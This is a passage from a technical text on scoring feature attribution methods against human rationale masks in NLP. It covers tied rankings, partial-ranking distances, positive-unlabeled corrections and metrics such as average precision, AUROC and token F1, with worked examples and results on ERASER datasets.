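To see how common such patterns are, Carton and colleagues deleted random tokens from the human rationales and measured how the model's output changed as they deleted more. If the output changes little after many deletions, the rationale contains redundant evidence, whereas a large change after a few deletions means the tokens depend on one another. They found more redundancy in the three classification datasets (WikiAttack, SST and Movie Reviews) and more dependence in the three that require comparing texts (MultiRC,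 FEVER and e-SNLI). The test depends on a particular model, so it describes human rationales only indirectly. But the pattern is plausible, since a film review can repeat its opinion many times, while recognizing a contradiction requires both of the conflicting statements.

A mask also omits evidence against the label, because it has no value below 0 to match a negative attribution score. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the word "interesting" counts against the negative label. An annotator asked to justify that label would leave it unmarked, just like "the". A method that sorts tokens by signed score would put "interesting" at the bottom, while one that sorts by absolute value might put it near the top. Both rankings fit the mask as long as "hate" comes first.

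### Rank correlation with ties

An evaluator might use Kendall's τ to measure the agreement between a method and a mask as a single number. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Methods A and B agree on 37 pairs and disagree on 8, so the τ between them is 29/45, or 0.64.

Ties complicate this because the evaluator has to decide what they mean. Kendall's *The Treatment of Ties in Ranking Problems* (1945) compares two ways of handling them, and Urbano and Marrero's *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) explains when each is appropriate. Urbano and Marrero quote Kendall's point that two items may be tied because they really are indistinguishable, or because the observer is "unable to discern such differences as exist". Both of Kendall's coefficients assume the second explanation.

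The coefficient τ-a applies when a true order without ties exists and an observer has failed to recognize part of it. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. The coefficient τ-b measures agreement between two observers when nobody knows the true order, so it reduces the denominator for the ties in each ranking. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite orders, N pairs in total, and t₁ and t₂ tied pairs in the two rankings:

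τ-a = (C − D) / N

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − t₁)(N − t₂))

The denominator of τ-b still penalizes a method for ordering tokens that the mask leaves tied. A method without ties has t₂ = 0, and the mask leaves N − t₁ = m(n − m) ordered pairs. The best possible method puts every marked token first, so C = m(n − m) and D = 0. Its τ-b is then

m(n − m) / √(m(n − m) × N) = √(m(n − m) / N),

which is the square root of the share of ordered pairs. For the invented review the limit is √(16/45), or 0.60, and Method B reaches it. For the typical film review it is 0.44, and for the typical e-SNLI pair 0.62. An evaluator who compared average τ-b across datasets could easily conclude that a method works better on e-SNLI when it had simply reached the limit on both. Statisticians have long known that such limits exist. Sillitto (1947), in *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in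 Rankings Containing Ties*, gave formulas for the highest attainable score when only one of the two rankings has ties.

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs instead removes the limit. Method B then scores 16/16, or 1, and Method A scores (15 − 1)/16, or 0.88. This is a sensible way to use a mask, but Method B's score means only that it got the 16 ordered pairs right. It doesn't show agreement with a full human ranking, because the other 29 pairs remain unchecked.

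#### Breaking the ties

Another repair is to turn the mask into a full ranking by breaking its ties at random. Urbano and Marrero report Woodbury's result that the average τ over all possible ways of breaking the ties in one ranking is exactly τ-a. For Method B that average is 16/45, or about 0.36, so random tie-breaking lowers the expected score of a method that made no detectable error.

A single random draw is also noisy. If an evaluator breaks the ties in the majority mask at random once and scores both methods against the result, Method A beats Method B 27% of the time and they score the same 23% of the time, even though B is better on the only disputed pair whose order the annotators' marks determine. Averaging over many texts reduces the noise but does not raise the expected score.

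Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) ran into this problem with e-SNLI in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They scored each token by the fraction of its three annotators who marked it, so a token could have only four possible scores. They broke the remaining ties at random, which they acknowledged adds variability to their results.

Breaking ties by position gives the same answer every time, but it adds an order that no annotator supplied. It can also happen by accident, because many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order. If ties in the invented review go to the earlier word, the article "A" ranks third and "film" last. Methods A and B then both have a τ of 0.20, and B's advantage disappears. If ties go to the later word, τ is 0.42 for A and 0.51 for B. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) calls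 arbitrary tie-breaking unacceptable when large sets of items have the same score, as nearly all the items in a mask do.

#### Reporting a range

In the bachelor's thesis *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*, Tsatsanis (2025) proposes reporting the lowest and highest τ that any way of breaking the ties could produce. One example compares two five-item rankings, each with a three-way tie. Their τ-b is 0.71, but τ can be anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on how the ties are broken. In tests on synthetic rankings and search system output, Tsatsanis found wide ranges even where τ-a or τ-b was at least 0.9, which researchers commonly take as strong agreement.

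Finding the range usually requires an algorithm, but it is easy when only the mask has ties. Breaking every tie in the method's order gives the highest value, and breaking every tie in the reverse order gives the lowest. With t tied pairs, the range runs from (C − D − t)/N to (C − D + t)/N. This is −0.29 to 1 for Method B, and −0.62 to 1 for a method that ranks every marked token first in the typical film review. Ranges this wide accurately reflect how little of the full order the mask determines, but they will rarely help anyone choose between methods.

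The ties in a mask might also be real, if the annotator considers all the unmarked words equally irrelevant. Urbano and Marrero mention this case as future work and suggest that an observer who orders two truly equal items should lose credit for the pair. Method B would then score (16 − 29)/45, or −0.29, the same as the bottom of its range. No method that gives every token a different score could do better, so this reading is useless for ranking methods unless the evaluator first treats nearly equal attribution scores as ties.

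#### Distances for partial rankings

Computer scientists reached similar conclusions by studying search results. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) measures the distance between two lists that each contain only a search engine's first k results. When both results in a pair appear in one list and neither appears in the other, the order the second engine would have given them is unknown. The paper assigns a penalty p to each such pair. With p = 0, the optimistic approach, a pair adds to the distance only if the lists definitely disagree about its order. With p = ½, the neutral approach, each unknown pair counts half as much as a definite disagreement.

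A mask contains less information than a top-k list, which orders its own members. It fits better into the framework of *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008), which describes a ranking with ties as a sequence of "buckets". Items in an earlier bucket precede items in a later one, and items in the same bucket are tied. A mask has two buckets, the marked tokens followed by the unmarked ones. The distance between two such rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, plus a penalty p for each pair tied in only one of them. Instead of the p term, the Hausdorff distance adds the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking or the number tied only in the second, whichever is larger.

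Without the penalty, the distance counts only opposite pairs, and *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) points out that this is not a metric when rankings have ties. In the invented review, two full rankings that both fit the mask are at distance 0 from it. A metric would then require them to be at distance 0 from each other, but they can differ on 29 pairs. A penalty between ½ and 1 makes the distance a metric, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states.

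The choice hardly matters for comparing attribution methods on one text, as the table of results for the invented review shows. A higher τ or a lower distance is better.

| Treatment of ties | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| τ-a (also the average over random tie-breaks) | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| τ-b | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Ties broken in favor of earlier words | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ties broken in favor of later words | 0.42 | 0.51 |
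| Range of τ over all tie-breaks | −0.33 to 0.96 | −0.29 to 1.00 |
| Distance with p = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance with p = ½ | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Hausdorff distance | 30 | 29 |

Every way of handling ties except breaking them by position separates the two methods only by the pair "save" and "moving". The 29 ties add the same amount to both distances, because neither method has ties of its own. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves more generally that its metrics for partial rankings stay within constant multiples of one another. The evaluator can therefore choose a formula mainly for convenience when comparing methods on the same text. The choice matters more across texts, because the formulas weight texts differently depending on their length and the share of tokens marked, but no formula recovers an order that the annotators did not provide.

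### Incomplete judgments in search evaluation

The methods above deal with ties and assume the ordered pairs are correct. Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on the other problem, incomplete judgments, because nobody can read millions of documents to find every relevant one. In the large test collections of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, assessors judge only a pool of documents that the participating systems ranked highly. Common measures count unjudged documents as irrelevant, just as evaluators usually count unmarked tokens as unimportant.

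Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tested how much this matters. They randomly discarded judgments from three TREC collections, keeping between 90% and 1% of them, then ranked the search systems again on each reduced set and compared the result with the original ranking. The usual measures, including mean average precision, changed the ranking considerably when many judgments were missing.

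Their alternative, bpref, uses only documents that an assessor has explicitly judged. If R documents are relevant, it looks at the first R judged irrelevant documents in a system's results and counts how many come before each relevant one:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − number of judged irrelevant documents above r / R),

where the sum runs over the relevant documents r. Unjudged documents have no effect. In the noisiest collection, a variant of bpref kept the ranking of systems essentially the same (τ around 0.9 or higher) until half of the judgments were gone. In one of the others it did so until only a quarter remained.

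For tokens, bpref works as intended only if the 0s in a mask are judgments, meaning that the annotator considered every word and rejected the unmarked ones. In the invented review, Method A then scores 0.75, because "save" comes before "moving", and Method B scores 1. Bpref cannot compare methods on a dataset in which annotators highlighted a few words and stopped, because the unmarked tokens are unjudged. With no irrelevant tokens to compare against, every method gets a perfect score of 1.

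A small change to the annotation could make it useful. Buckley and Voorhees point out that N irrelevant and R relevant judgments together define N × R preferences, so yes-or-no judgments are an efficient way to collect preferences. Suppose an annotator has marked 82 tokens in a film review and then judges randomly chosen unmarked tokens until 100 have been found irrelevant. The evaluator then has 8,200 pairs in which a person has judged both tokens. Any relevant tokens found in the sample also help estimate how incomplete the original marks were. The 82 marked tokens would still be tied with one another.

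Buckley and Voorhees discarded judgments at random, and this randomness is essential. They state that bpref would be valid for pooled judgments if, among documents that a given system returns at a given rank, relevant and irrelevant ones were equally likely to have been judged. Highlighting severely violates this assumption because annotators record a judgment only when they find a word relevant. Buckley and Voorhees also worry that a new system might find documents for different reasons than the systems that supplied the pool. An attribution method that correctly identifies subtle cues would face the same disadvantage if annotators marked only the obvious ones.

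Büttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, automatically build a less biased set of judgments from a biased one. They report more accurate evaluation than with other approaches such as bpref, especially when the manual judgments are plentiful but strongly biased against some systems. An equivalent for tokens would train a model to predict which unmarked words are relevant. Those predictions would be a risky reference for attribution, because they could reflect the same accidental patterns in the data that the classifier under study has learned.

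### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

A mask with gaps has the same structure as the data in positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of machine learning in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest have no label. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A disease missing from the list may be undiagnosed rather than absent. For tokens, "positive" means relevant and "labeled" means marked.

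The basic relationship in Bekker and Davis's framework is

Pr(marked) = e × Pr(relevant),

where e is the probability that the annotator marks a token of this kind if it is relevant. They call e the propensity score. An unmarked token may be irrelevant, or it may be relevant with a low e. The mask alone cannot separate these explanations, so every remedy needs an assumption about e.

The simplest assumption is that e is the same for all relevant tokens, so the marked ones are a random sample of them. Bekker and Davis call this "selected completely at random", and it makes several corrections possible. Taken at face value, the original marks in Movie Reviews cover about 39% of the relevant tokens. If those were a random sample, measured recall (the share of marked tokens that a method finds) would still be right on average, because a method that finds 80% of all relevant tokens would find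 about 80% of the marked ones. Measured precision (the share of a method's chosen tokens that are marked) would be far too low, at about 0.39 for a method that chose only relevant tokens.

DeYoung and colleagues warn that recall is only a noisy measure of completeness on datasets without comprehensive rationales. Under random selection, precision has the more serious problem, and average precision and AUPRC both depend on precision.

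*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives a correction for another measure, the AUC, which here is the probability that a marked token outranks an unmarked one. If a fraction α of the unmarked tokens is relevant, the corrected value is

AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α).

The term α/2 reflects that a marked token should rank above an overlooked relevant one about half the time. With α = 0.126, the estimate for Movie Reviews, a perfect method would have a measured AUC of 0.94, and a measured value of 0.80 would be corrected to 0.84. The correction applies the same formula to every method, so it cannot change which of two methods scores higher on the dataset. It helps in judging how good a method is in absolute terms, or in comparing datasets with different amounts of missing evidence. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled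 data* (2015) likewise uses the ranking of examples to estimate the counts used to calculate such measures, and notes that evaluations sometimes assume every unlabeled example is negative.

Marked tokens are not a random sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that labeled examples are often easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The Movie Reviews guidelines allowed skimming, which made such a bias more likely. People also tend to mark phrases, so if they mark one word, they are likely to mark its neighbors.

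When e varies, ranking tokens by how often annotators mark them can give the wrong order. For example, a phrase in a plot summary might be relevant with probability 0.9, but annotators might mark it only 30% of the time when it is relevant, so its chance of being marked is 0.27. A phrase in the final paragraph with a relevance probability of 0.6 and a propensity of 0.8 has a 0.48 chance of being marked, so it would rank higher even though it is less likely to be relevant.

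Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, the probabilistic gap, that does preserve the order. It holds that the more clearly positive an example is, the more likely it is to be labeled. Both factors in Pr(marked) = e × Pr(relevant) then rise together, so sorting tokens by their probability of being marked also sorts them by their probability of being relevant. The assumption is plausible for short texts that annotators read in full, marking the obvious words and often leaving out the doubtful ones. It is much less plausible for long reviews in which annotators skim some passages.

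Even where the assumption holds, a single mask is not enough to rank the tokens. Each 0 or 1 from one annotator is a single outcome of a chance process, and estimating the underlying probability requires many annotators or a model trained on many texts. The resulting order would also differ from an attribution ranking, because it sorts words by how likely they are to be relevant at all rather than by how much they matter. For example, nearly every annotator might mark a mildly positive adjective as support for a positive label, while fewer mark a subtle remark that matters more to the verdict.

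Bekker and Davis also explain how the probabilistic gap can identify reliable negatives, which would supply the tokens judged irrelevant that bpref requires. The procedure selects unlabeled examples whose estimated chance of having a label is lower than that of every labeled example. Chiang and Lee found that annotators mark even stop words, so the procedure would probably select very few tokens. If "the" is sometimes marked as part of a phrase, hardly any word is less likely to be marked.

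If evaluators know how e varies, they can correct for it without assuming random selection. To measure this variation, they could have people mark the same texts twice, once under the original instructions and once exhaustively, then check which kinds of relevant words the original marks tend to miss. The ERASER figures for Movie Reviews compare different reviews, so evaluators cannot tell from them whether annotators missed mostly weak evidence or skipped whole passages.

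## Scoring a ranking against marked tokens

Several measures compare a method's whole ranking with a mask, so the evaluator does not have to decide how many top-scoring tokens count as the explanation. These measures use the scores only to order the tokens, so Method A's score for "superb" could rise from 0.40 to 0.90 or fall to 0.19 without changing any of them.

### Precision, recall and pairs

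Going down a ranking, precision is the share of the tokens so far that annotators marked, and recall is the share of all marked tokens found so far. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each marked token and averages these values:

AP = (1/m) × Σ (marked tokens at or above the rank of t) / (rank of t),

where the sum runs over the m marked tokens t. A ranking that puts every marked token first scores 1.

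The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) comes from lowering a threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plotting precision against recall along the way. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) writes it as an integral of precision over recall, calculated for each text. AP is one way to calculate this area, as a sum of rectangles:

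AP = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ,

where Rⱼ and Pⱼ are the recall and precision at the j-th threshold. Another way is to join the points of the curve with straight lines, and on short texts the two can differ a lot. For Method A and the majority mask, the rectangles give 0.83 and the straight lines 0.79. For Method B and annotator 3, they give 0.50 and 0.25. An "AUPRC" from one study is therefore not always comparable with an "AP" from another.

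Both names are in regular use. DeYoung and colleagues chose AUPRC for ERASER, and the software packages *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) and *EvalxNLP* (2025) include it for comparing attribution methods. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) reports AP, as does *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) for methods with continuous scores.

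AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the AUC of the previous section, the share of marked-unmarked pairs that a method puts in the right order:

AUROC = (C + T/2) / (m(n − m)),

where C is the number of pairs in the right order and T the number of pairs with equal scores.

Two simpler measures use only part of the ranking. Recall at k is the share of the marked tokens that appear among the top k. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first marked token, so lower-ranked marked tokens do not affect it.

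If an annotator marked only one token, AP equals the reciprocal rank of that token. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model reads "A report about the Impressionists" and must continue with "has" rather than "have". The reference marks only "report", the noun that the verb agrees with. A method that ranks "A" first and "report" second gets an AP of 0.50. Sarti and colleagues point out that the model might reasonably rely on "A", because a singular noun has to follow it.

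### Three references for one review

The table scores Methods A and B on the invented review. Annotator 1 marked the same words as the majority mask.

| Measure | Majority mask: A | Majority mask: B | Annotator 2: A | Annotator 2: B | Annotator 3: A | Annotator 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
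| Recall at 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Method A ranks the two words of the majority mask first and third, so its AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Method B ranks them first and second, so its AP is 1.00. Annotator 2 also marked "save", which A ranks second and B sixth. Against this annotator's three marked words, A's AP rises to 1.00 and B's drops to (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6)/3 = 0.83. Annotator 3 marked only "superb", which B ranks second, so B's AP is 0.50.

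The winner therefore depends on which annotator supplies the reference and on how the evaluator combines the annotations. B wins against the majority mask, but A wins by 0.94 to 0.78 if the evaluator scores the methods against each annotator separately and averages the results.

The largest gap in the table, between A's 1.00 and B's 0.50, comes from a 0.01 difference between B's scores for "moving" and "superb". AP is very sensitive to the first few ranks, whereas in AUROC the same mistake is one wrong pair out of nine.

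### AP and AUROC on sparse marks

When annotators mark only a small share of a long text, AUROC can be high for a ranking that few people would find useful. For example, a text might have 1,000 tokens with 10 marked, and a method might rank 50 unmarked tokens first, then the 10 marked ones. The marked tokens outrank 940 of the 990 unmarked tokens, so AUROC is 0.95. But someone reading down the ranking sees 50 irrelevant tokens before the first relevant one, and AP is only 0.10.

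Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, report AP as well as AUROC for this reason. They trained sentiment classifiers with an extra penalty for attributions that differ from human rationales, then measured agreement with AUROC, AP and recall at k. For a classifier trained without the penalty, attention scored higher on Movie Reviews than on SST by AUROC (70.0 and 35.6, on a scale of 0 to 100), but lower by AP (27.7 and 39.8, on the same scale).

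AUROC is the better guide here because a random ranking has an expected AUROC of 50 on any dataset. Attention scored above that on the long reviews and below it on the short excerpts. Its AP is higher on SST largely because a much larger share of each excerpt is marked.

AP is better than AUROC for judging whether a method's top tokens are relevant. In one training setup, Ferreira and colleagues required attention to match the rationales closely. AUROC on Movie Reviews fell from 70.0 to 68.8, while AP rose from 27.7 to 31.7 and recall at k rose from 28.2 to 32.6. This could happen if training moved some marked words to the top and others further down. The change in AUROC is smaller than the variation between training runs, but an evaluator who reported only AUROC would have missed the improvement at the top.

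Sarti and colleagues worked with very sparse human annotations in machine translation, which mark only the few words in earlier sentences that determine a translation, such as the noun that makes a French pronoun feminine. They chose AUPRC because it needs no rule for deciding which scores count as high, and described it as an upper bound on plausibility, as if the best possible rule had been picked. For their main results they preferred macro F1, which does need such a rule, and considered it a lower bound. They averaged it in a way meant to account for the sparse marks.

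"Upper bound" is useful as an intuition but not strictly true. Method B has an AP of 0.50 against annotator 3, but its top two tokens have a higher F1, 0.67. AUPRC reflects only the order of tokens, although Sarti and colleagues also credit it with reflecting their degree of importance.

AUPRC doesn't require a threshold, which is useful in small studies. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset. That left no validation set for choosing a threshold, so the study used AUPRC along with precision and recall at several fixed percentages of the tokens.

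### Averaging over texts or pooling tokens

Evaluators usually score a method on a whole dataset by calculating AP for each text and taking the mean, called mean average precision (MAP). They could instead pool the tokens of all texts into one ranking and score it once. The two results can differ greatly because attribution scores from different texts may be on different scales. Integrated Gradients scores add up to a different total for each text, and attention weights always add up to 1, so they tend to be smaller in long texts.

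Suppose Method B scores a second review in the same pattern as the first, with two marked words on top, but every score is a tenth as large. Its AP is 1.00 on each review, so its MAP is also 1.00. If the words from both reviews are pooled into one ranking, five unmarked words from the first review rank above the marked words from the second, and AP falls to 0.70.

For this reason, Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) averaged per text in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. Participants in their competition had to predict how good a machine translation was and identify the words that made it worse. Annotators had marked between 9% and 21% of the words, depending on the languages and whether the words were in the original or the translation.

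Averaging also gives every text the same weight, while pooling gives long texts more. The main drawback of averaging is that AP and AUROC are undefined for a text with no marked tokens. Fomicheva and colleagues left out translations that the annotators considered perfect, since these had no errors to mark. This removed 282 of the 1,000 Estonian-English sentences but only 119 of the 1,180 Russian-German ones. In a hate speech dataset, the same step would remove every harmless comment, so the evaluation would not cover which words a method highlights in them. Pooling keeps such texts, and a method scores lower if it gives their words high values.

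### What a random ranking scores

It is tempting to assume that a random ranking has an AP equal to the share of marked tokens. The true value is higher, and it follows from considering each rank in turn. In a random order, the token at rank i is a marked one with probability m/n. If it is, the marked tokens up to that rank include the token itself and, on average, (i − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1) of the tokens above it. Dividing by i gives the expected precision, and averaging over all n ranks gives

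expected AP = (1/n) × [H + (m − 1)(n − H)/(n − 1)],

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general version for rankings that stop at a given length.

For the majority mask, n = 10, m = 2 and H = 2.93, so the chance level is 0.37, which is 0.17 higher than the fraction of tokens marked (0.20). The difference arises because each marked token counts towards the precision at its own rank. A marked token ranked first therefore has a precision of 1, however few tokens are marked.

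This effect is large in short texts and almost disappears in long ones. The table uses the same rounded averages as the earlier count of ordered pairs.

| Text | Tokens | Marked | Share marked | Expected AP of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, annotator 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Review, majority mask | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Review, annotator 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| e-SNLI | 21 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
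| MultiRC | 322 | 70 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| FEVER | 321 | 54 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The text in the Impressionists example has five words and one mark, so the chance level is 0.46. The method that ranked "report" second had an AP of 0.50, hardly better than chance.

The AP of a random ranking also varies a lot on short texts. Manzhos and colleagues derive its variance as well as its mean. For the invented review and the majority mask, the standard deviation is 0.20, and a random ranking matches or beats Method A's 0.83 about 4% of the time. The standard deviation of the mean AP over 100 such reviews is 0.02, so a lead of 0.02 over chance would still mean little.

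Differences in chance level can also look like differences in quality between groups of texts. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* compares mean agreement between demographic groups and reports the largest gap as a measure of unfairness. If one group's texts were shorter or more densely marked, even random scores would produce a gap in AUPRC. Subtracting each text's chance level before averaging would remove the part of the gap that comes from chance.

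### ERASER's early results

DeYoung and colleagues reported AUPRC for three scoring methods on all seven ERASER datasets, and for random scores averaged over ten runs. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The classifiers were recurrent networks built on BERT, an early language model. For Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose texts were too long for BERT, they were built on simpler word vectors.

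| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

The methods score highest on CoS-E, but this is weak evidence that they agree with people, because random scores reach 0.594 there (last column). LIME and the gradient do worse than that, and attention does only 0.012 better. The classifier was also right on fewer than half of the questions, so its attributions often explain a wrong answer.

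LIME scores 0.544 on CoS-E and 0.513 on e-SNLI, but the CoS-E score is below chance and the e-SNLI score is well above it. To correct for this, we can subtract the chance level from each score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance, as Cohen's κ does for agreement between annotators. LIME's corrected scores are −0.12 on CoS-E and 0.24 on e-SNLI.

The order of the methods also changes between datasets. On Movie Reviews, attention scores 0.417 and LIME scores 0.280, which is only slightly above random. On e-SNLI, LIME scores 0.513 and attention scores 0.395. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention does better on AUPRC, which suggests closer agreement with human rationales. That holds for Movie Reviews and MultiRC, but LIME is clearly ahead on FEVER and e-SNLI. Attention's very large lead on Evidence Inference and BoolQ is probably an artifact of tied scores,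 as explained below.

The random row is also more reliable than a chance level calculated from a dataset's averages. The formula gives 0.33 for a text of CoS-E's average length with one marked passage of average length. Since random scores reached 0.594, many CoS-E texts presumably have much denser marks than this average case. An evaluator who prefers the formula should apply it to each text's mask and then average the results.

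### Choices that change the score unnoticed

The formulas assume one score and one mark per token. Producing those scores and marks takes several decisions, any of which can change the result by more than the usual gap between two methods.

#### Word pieces

Attanasio and colleagues, like Mihaila, count every piece of a marked word as marked. This keeps the model's own tokens, but a word split into four pieces then has four times as much influence on AP as a word in one piece.

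The alternative is to merge the scores of the pieces into one score per word by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The sum favors long and rare words, which models split most. Suppose the invented review ended in "mockumentary" instead of "film", and a model split the word into three pieces, each with the 0.12 that Method B gives "film". The mean or maximum would keep the word in third place and B's AP against the majority mask at 1.00, but the sum would raise the word's score to 0.36, which would move it to first place and lower B's AP to 0.58.

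#### Combining the embedding values, and the sign

Zaman and Belinkov compared the mean and the L2 norm, two common ways of combining a gradient method's embedding values into one score per token. The mean keeps the sign, so positive and negative values can cancel out. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) measures only overall size and is never negative. They averaged e-SNLI results over three BERT classifiers.

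| Method | MAP with the mean | MAP with the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.413 | 0.653 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.633 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.653 | 0.653 |

Input × gradient multiplies each embedding value by its gradient. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that ignores some negative signals inside the network. With the mean, input × gradient scores slightly below LIME (0.407) and far below occlusion (0.547), which scores a word by hiding it from the model. With the L2 norm, it scores well above both. Two papers that each reported only one of these versions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about gradient methods.

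The absolute gradient hardly changes because its values are already positive and cannot cancel out. This suggests that the mean does badly because of the signs, though the comparison does not separate the effect of values cancelling within a token from the effect of ranking negative scores at the bottom.

Sign also matters once each token has a single score. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a method might give "hate" a score of 0.5 and "interesting" a score of −0.6 for the negative label. If the annotator marked only "hate", ranking by signed scores gives an AP of 1.00, and ranking by absolute values gives 0.50. Ferreira and colleagues take absolute values of all signed scores, and on e-SNLI the unsigned versions agreed far better with people, even though signed scores seem better suited to a mask that contains only evidence for the label. The signs of gradient scores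 may be too unreliable to help.

#### Tied scores

Ties are common. Fomicheva and colleagues accepted systems that output only 0 or 1 for each word, and LIME as first published leaves all but K words without a score. To see how much the treatment of ties matters, suppose, as an extreme case, that a method gives all ten words of the invented review the same score and the evaluator compares those scores with the majority mask.

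| Treatment of the ties | Score |
|---|---|
| AP, with all tied tokens passing the threshold together | 0.20 |
| AP, with ties going to the later word | 0.21 |
| AP, average over random orders | 0.37 |
| AP, with ties going to the earlier word | 0.42 |
| AUPRC, with straight lines between points | 0.60 |
| AUROC, with each tie counting half | 0.50 |

The method's scores contain no information about the review, but its AUPRC can be 0.60. The straight-line calculation conventionally starts the curve at recall 0 and precision 1. Because every token is tied, the only other point is at recall 1 and precision m/n, so the area under the line between them is (1 + m/n)/2. In a long text with very few marks, this area is just over one half.

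That would explain the oddest figures in the ERASER table. If the attention weights were all tied, the straight-line AUPRC would be about 0.51 on Evidence Inference and 0.54 on BoolQ, with m/n estimated from the random scores. The reported values are close, at 0.506 and 0.525. Attention weights spread over thousands of tokens are tiny, and rounding could easily make them equal. On Evidence Inference, deleting the tokens with the most attention also affected the model's output no more than deleting random ones. The AUPRC of 0.506 is therefore weak evidence that attention was concentrated on the passages the doctors marked.

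Evaluators can avoid the problem by using the rectangle formula for AP and averaging over random orders of the tied tokens, so that an uninformative method scores exactly at chance level. For a method that scores only K words, they can also stop the ranking at K. Manzhos and colleagues then divide by the smaller of m and K. Always dividing by K would limit a perfect six-word explanation of the invented review to 0.33, because only two words are marked.

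#### Which label to explain

An attribution explains one output and a human rationale justifies one label, so the two may differ when the classifier is wrong. Attanasio and colleagues demonstrate their software on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment model classifies as positive with a probability of 0.92. SHAP gives its highest scores for the positive label to the two occurrences of "great" and about zero to "nap". An annotator explaining why the sentence is negative would probably mark "nap", so SHAP would get a low AP even if it had correctly identified the words that caused the model's error.

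Evaluators can instead explain the gold label, which the annotators justified. Zaman and Belinkov compared attributions for the model's top prediction with attributions for its loss, a measure of its error on the gold label. On e-SNLI, occlusion had a MAP of 0.547 for the prediction and 0.476 for the loss, and Shapley value sampling had 0.522 and 0.460. The choice made almost no difference for most gradient methods. The predicted and gold labels differ only when the model is wrong, so part of the drop in MAP probably comes from using the loss instead of the model's score.

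*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, repeats the advice to test only texts that the model classifies correctly and with enough confidence. The explanation and the rationale then concern the same label, which makes AP easier to interpret. However, this leaves out the model's mistakes, and people often want explanations to find out why a model made a mistake.

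## Deciding how many top-scoring tokens to compare

Many evaluators compare only a method's k highest-scoring tokens with the mask, ignoring the order among them. This matches how people usually see explanations, as a few highlighted words. But someone has to choose k, and that choice can determine which method scores best.

### Token F1 and intersection over union

Suppose a method selects k tokens, annotators marked m, and c tokens are in both sets. Precision is then c/k and recall is c/m. Token F1 combines the two, and intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared tokens by all tokens in either set:

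token F1 = 2c / (k + m)

IoU = c / (k + m − c)

The table applies both to the invented review and its majority mask, which contains "superb" and "moving".

| k | Token F1: A | Token F1: B | IoU: A | IoU: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
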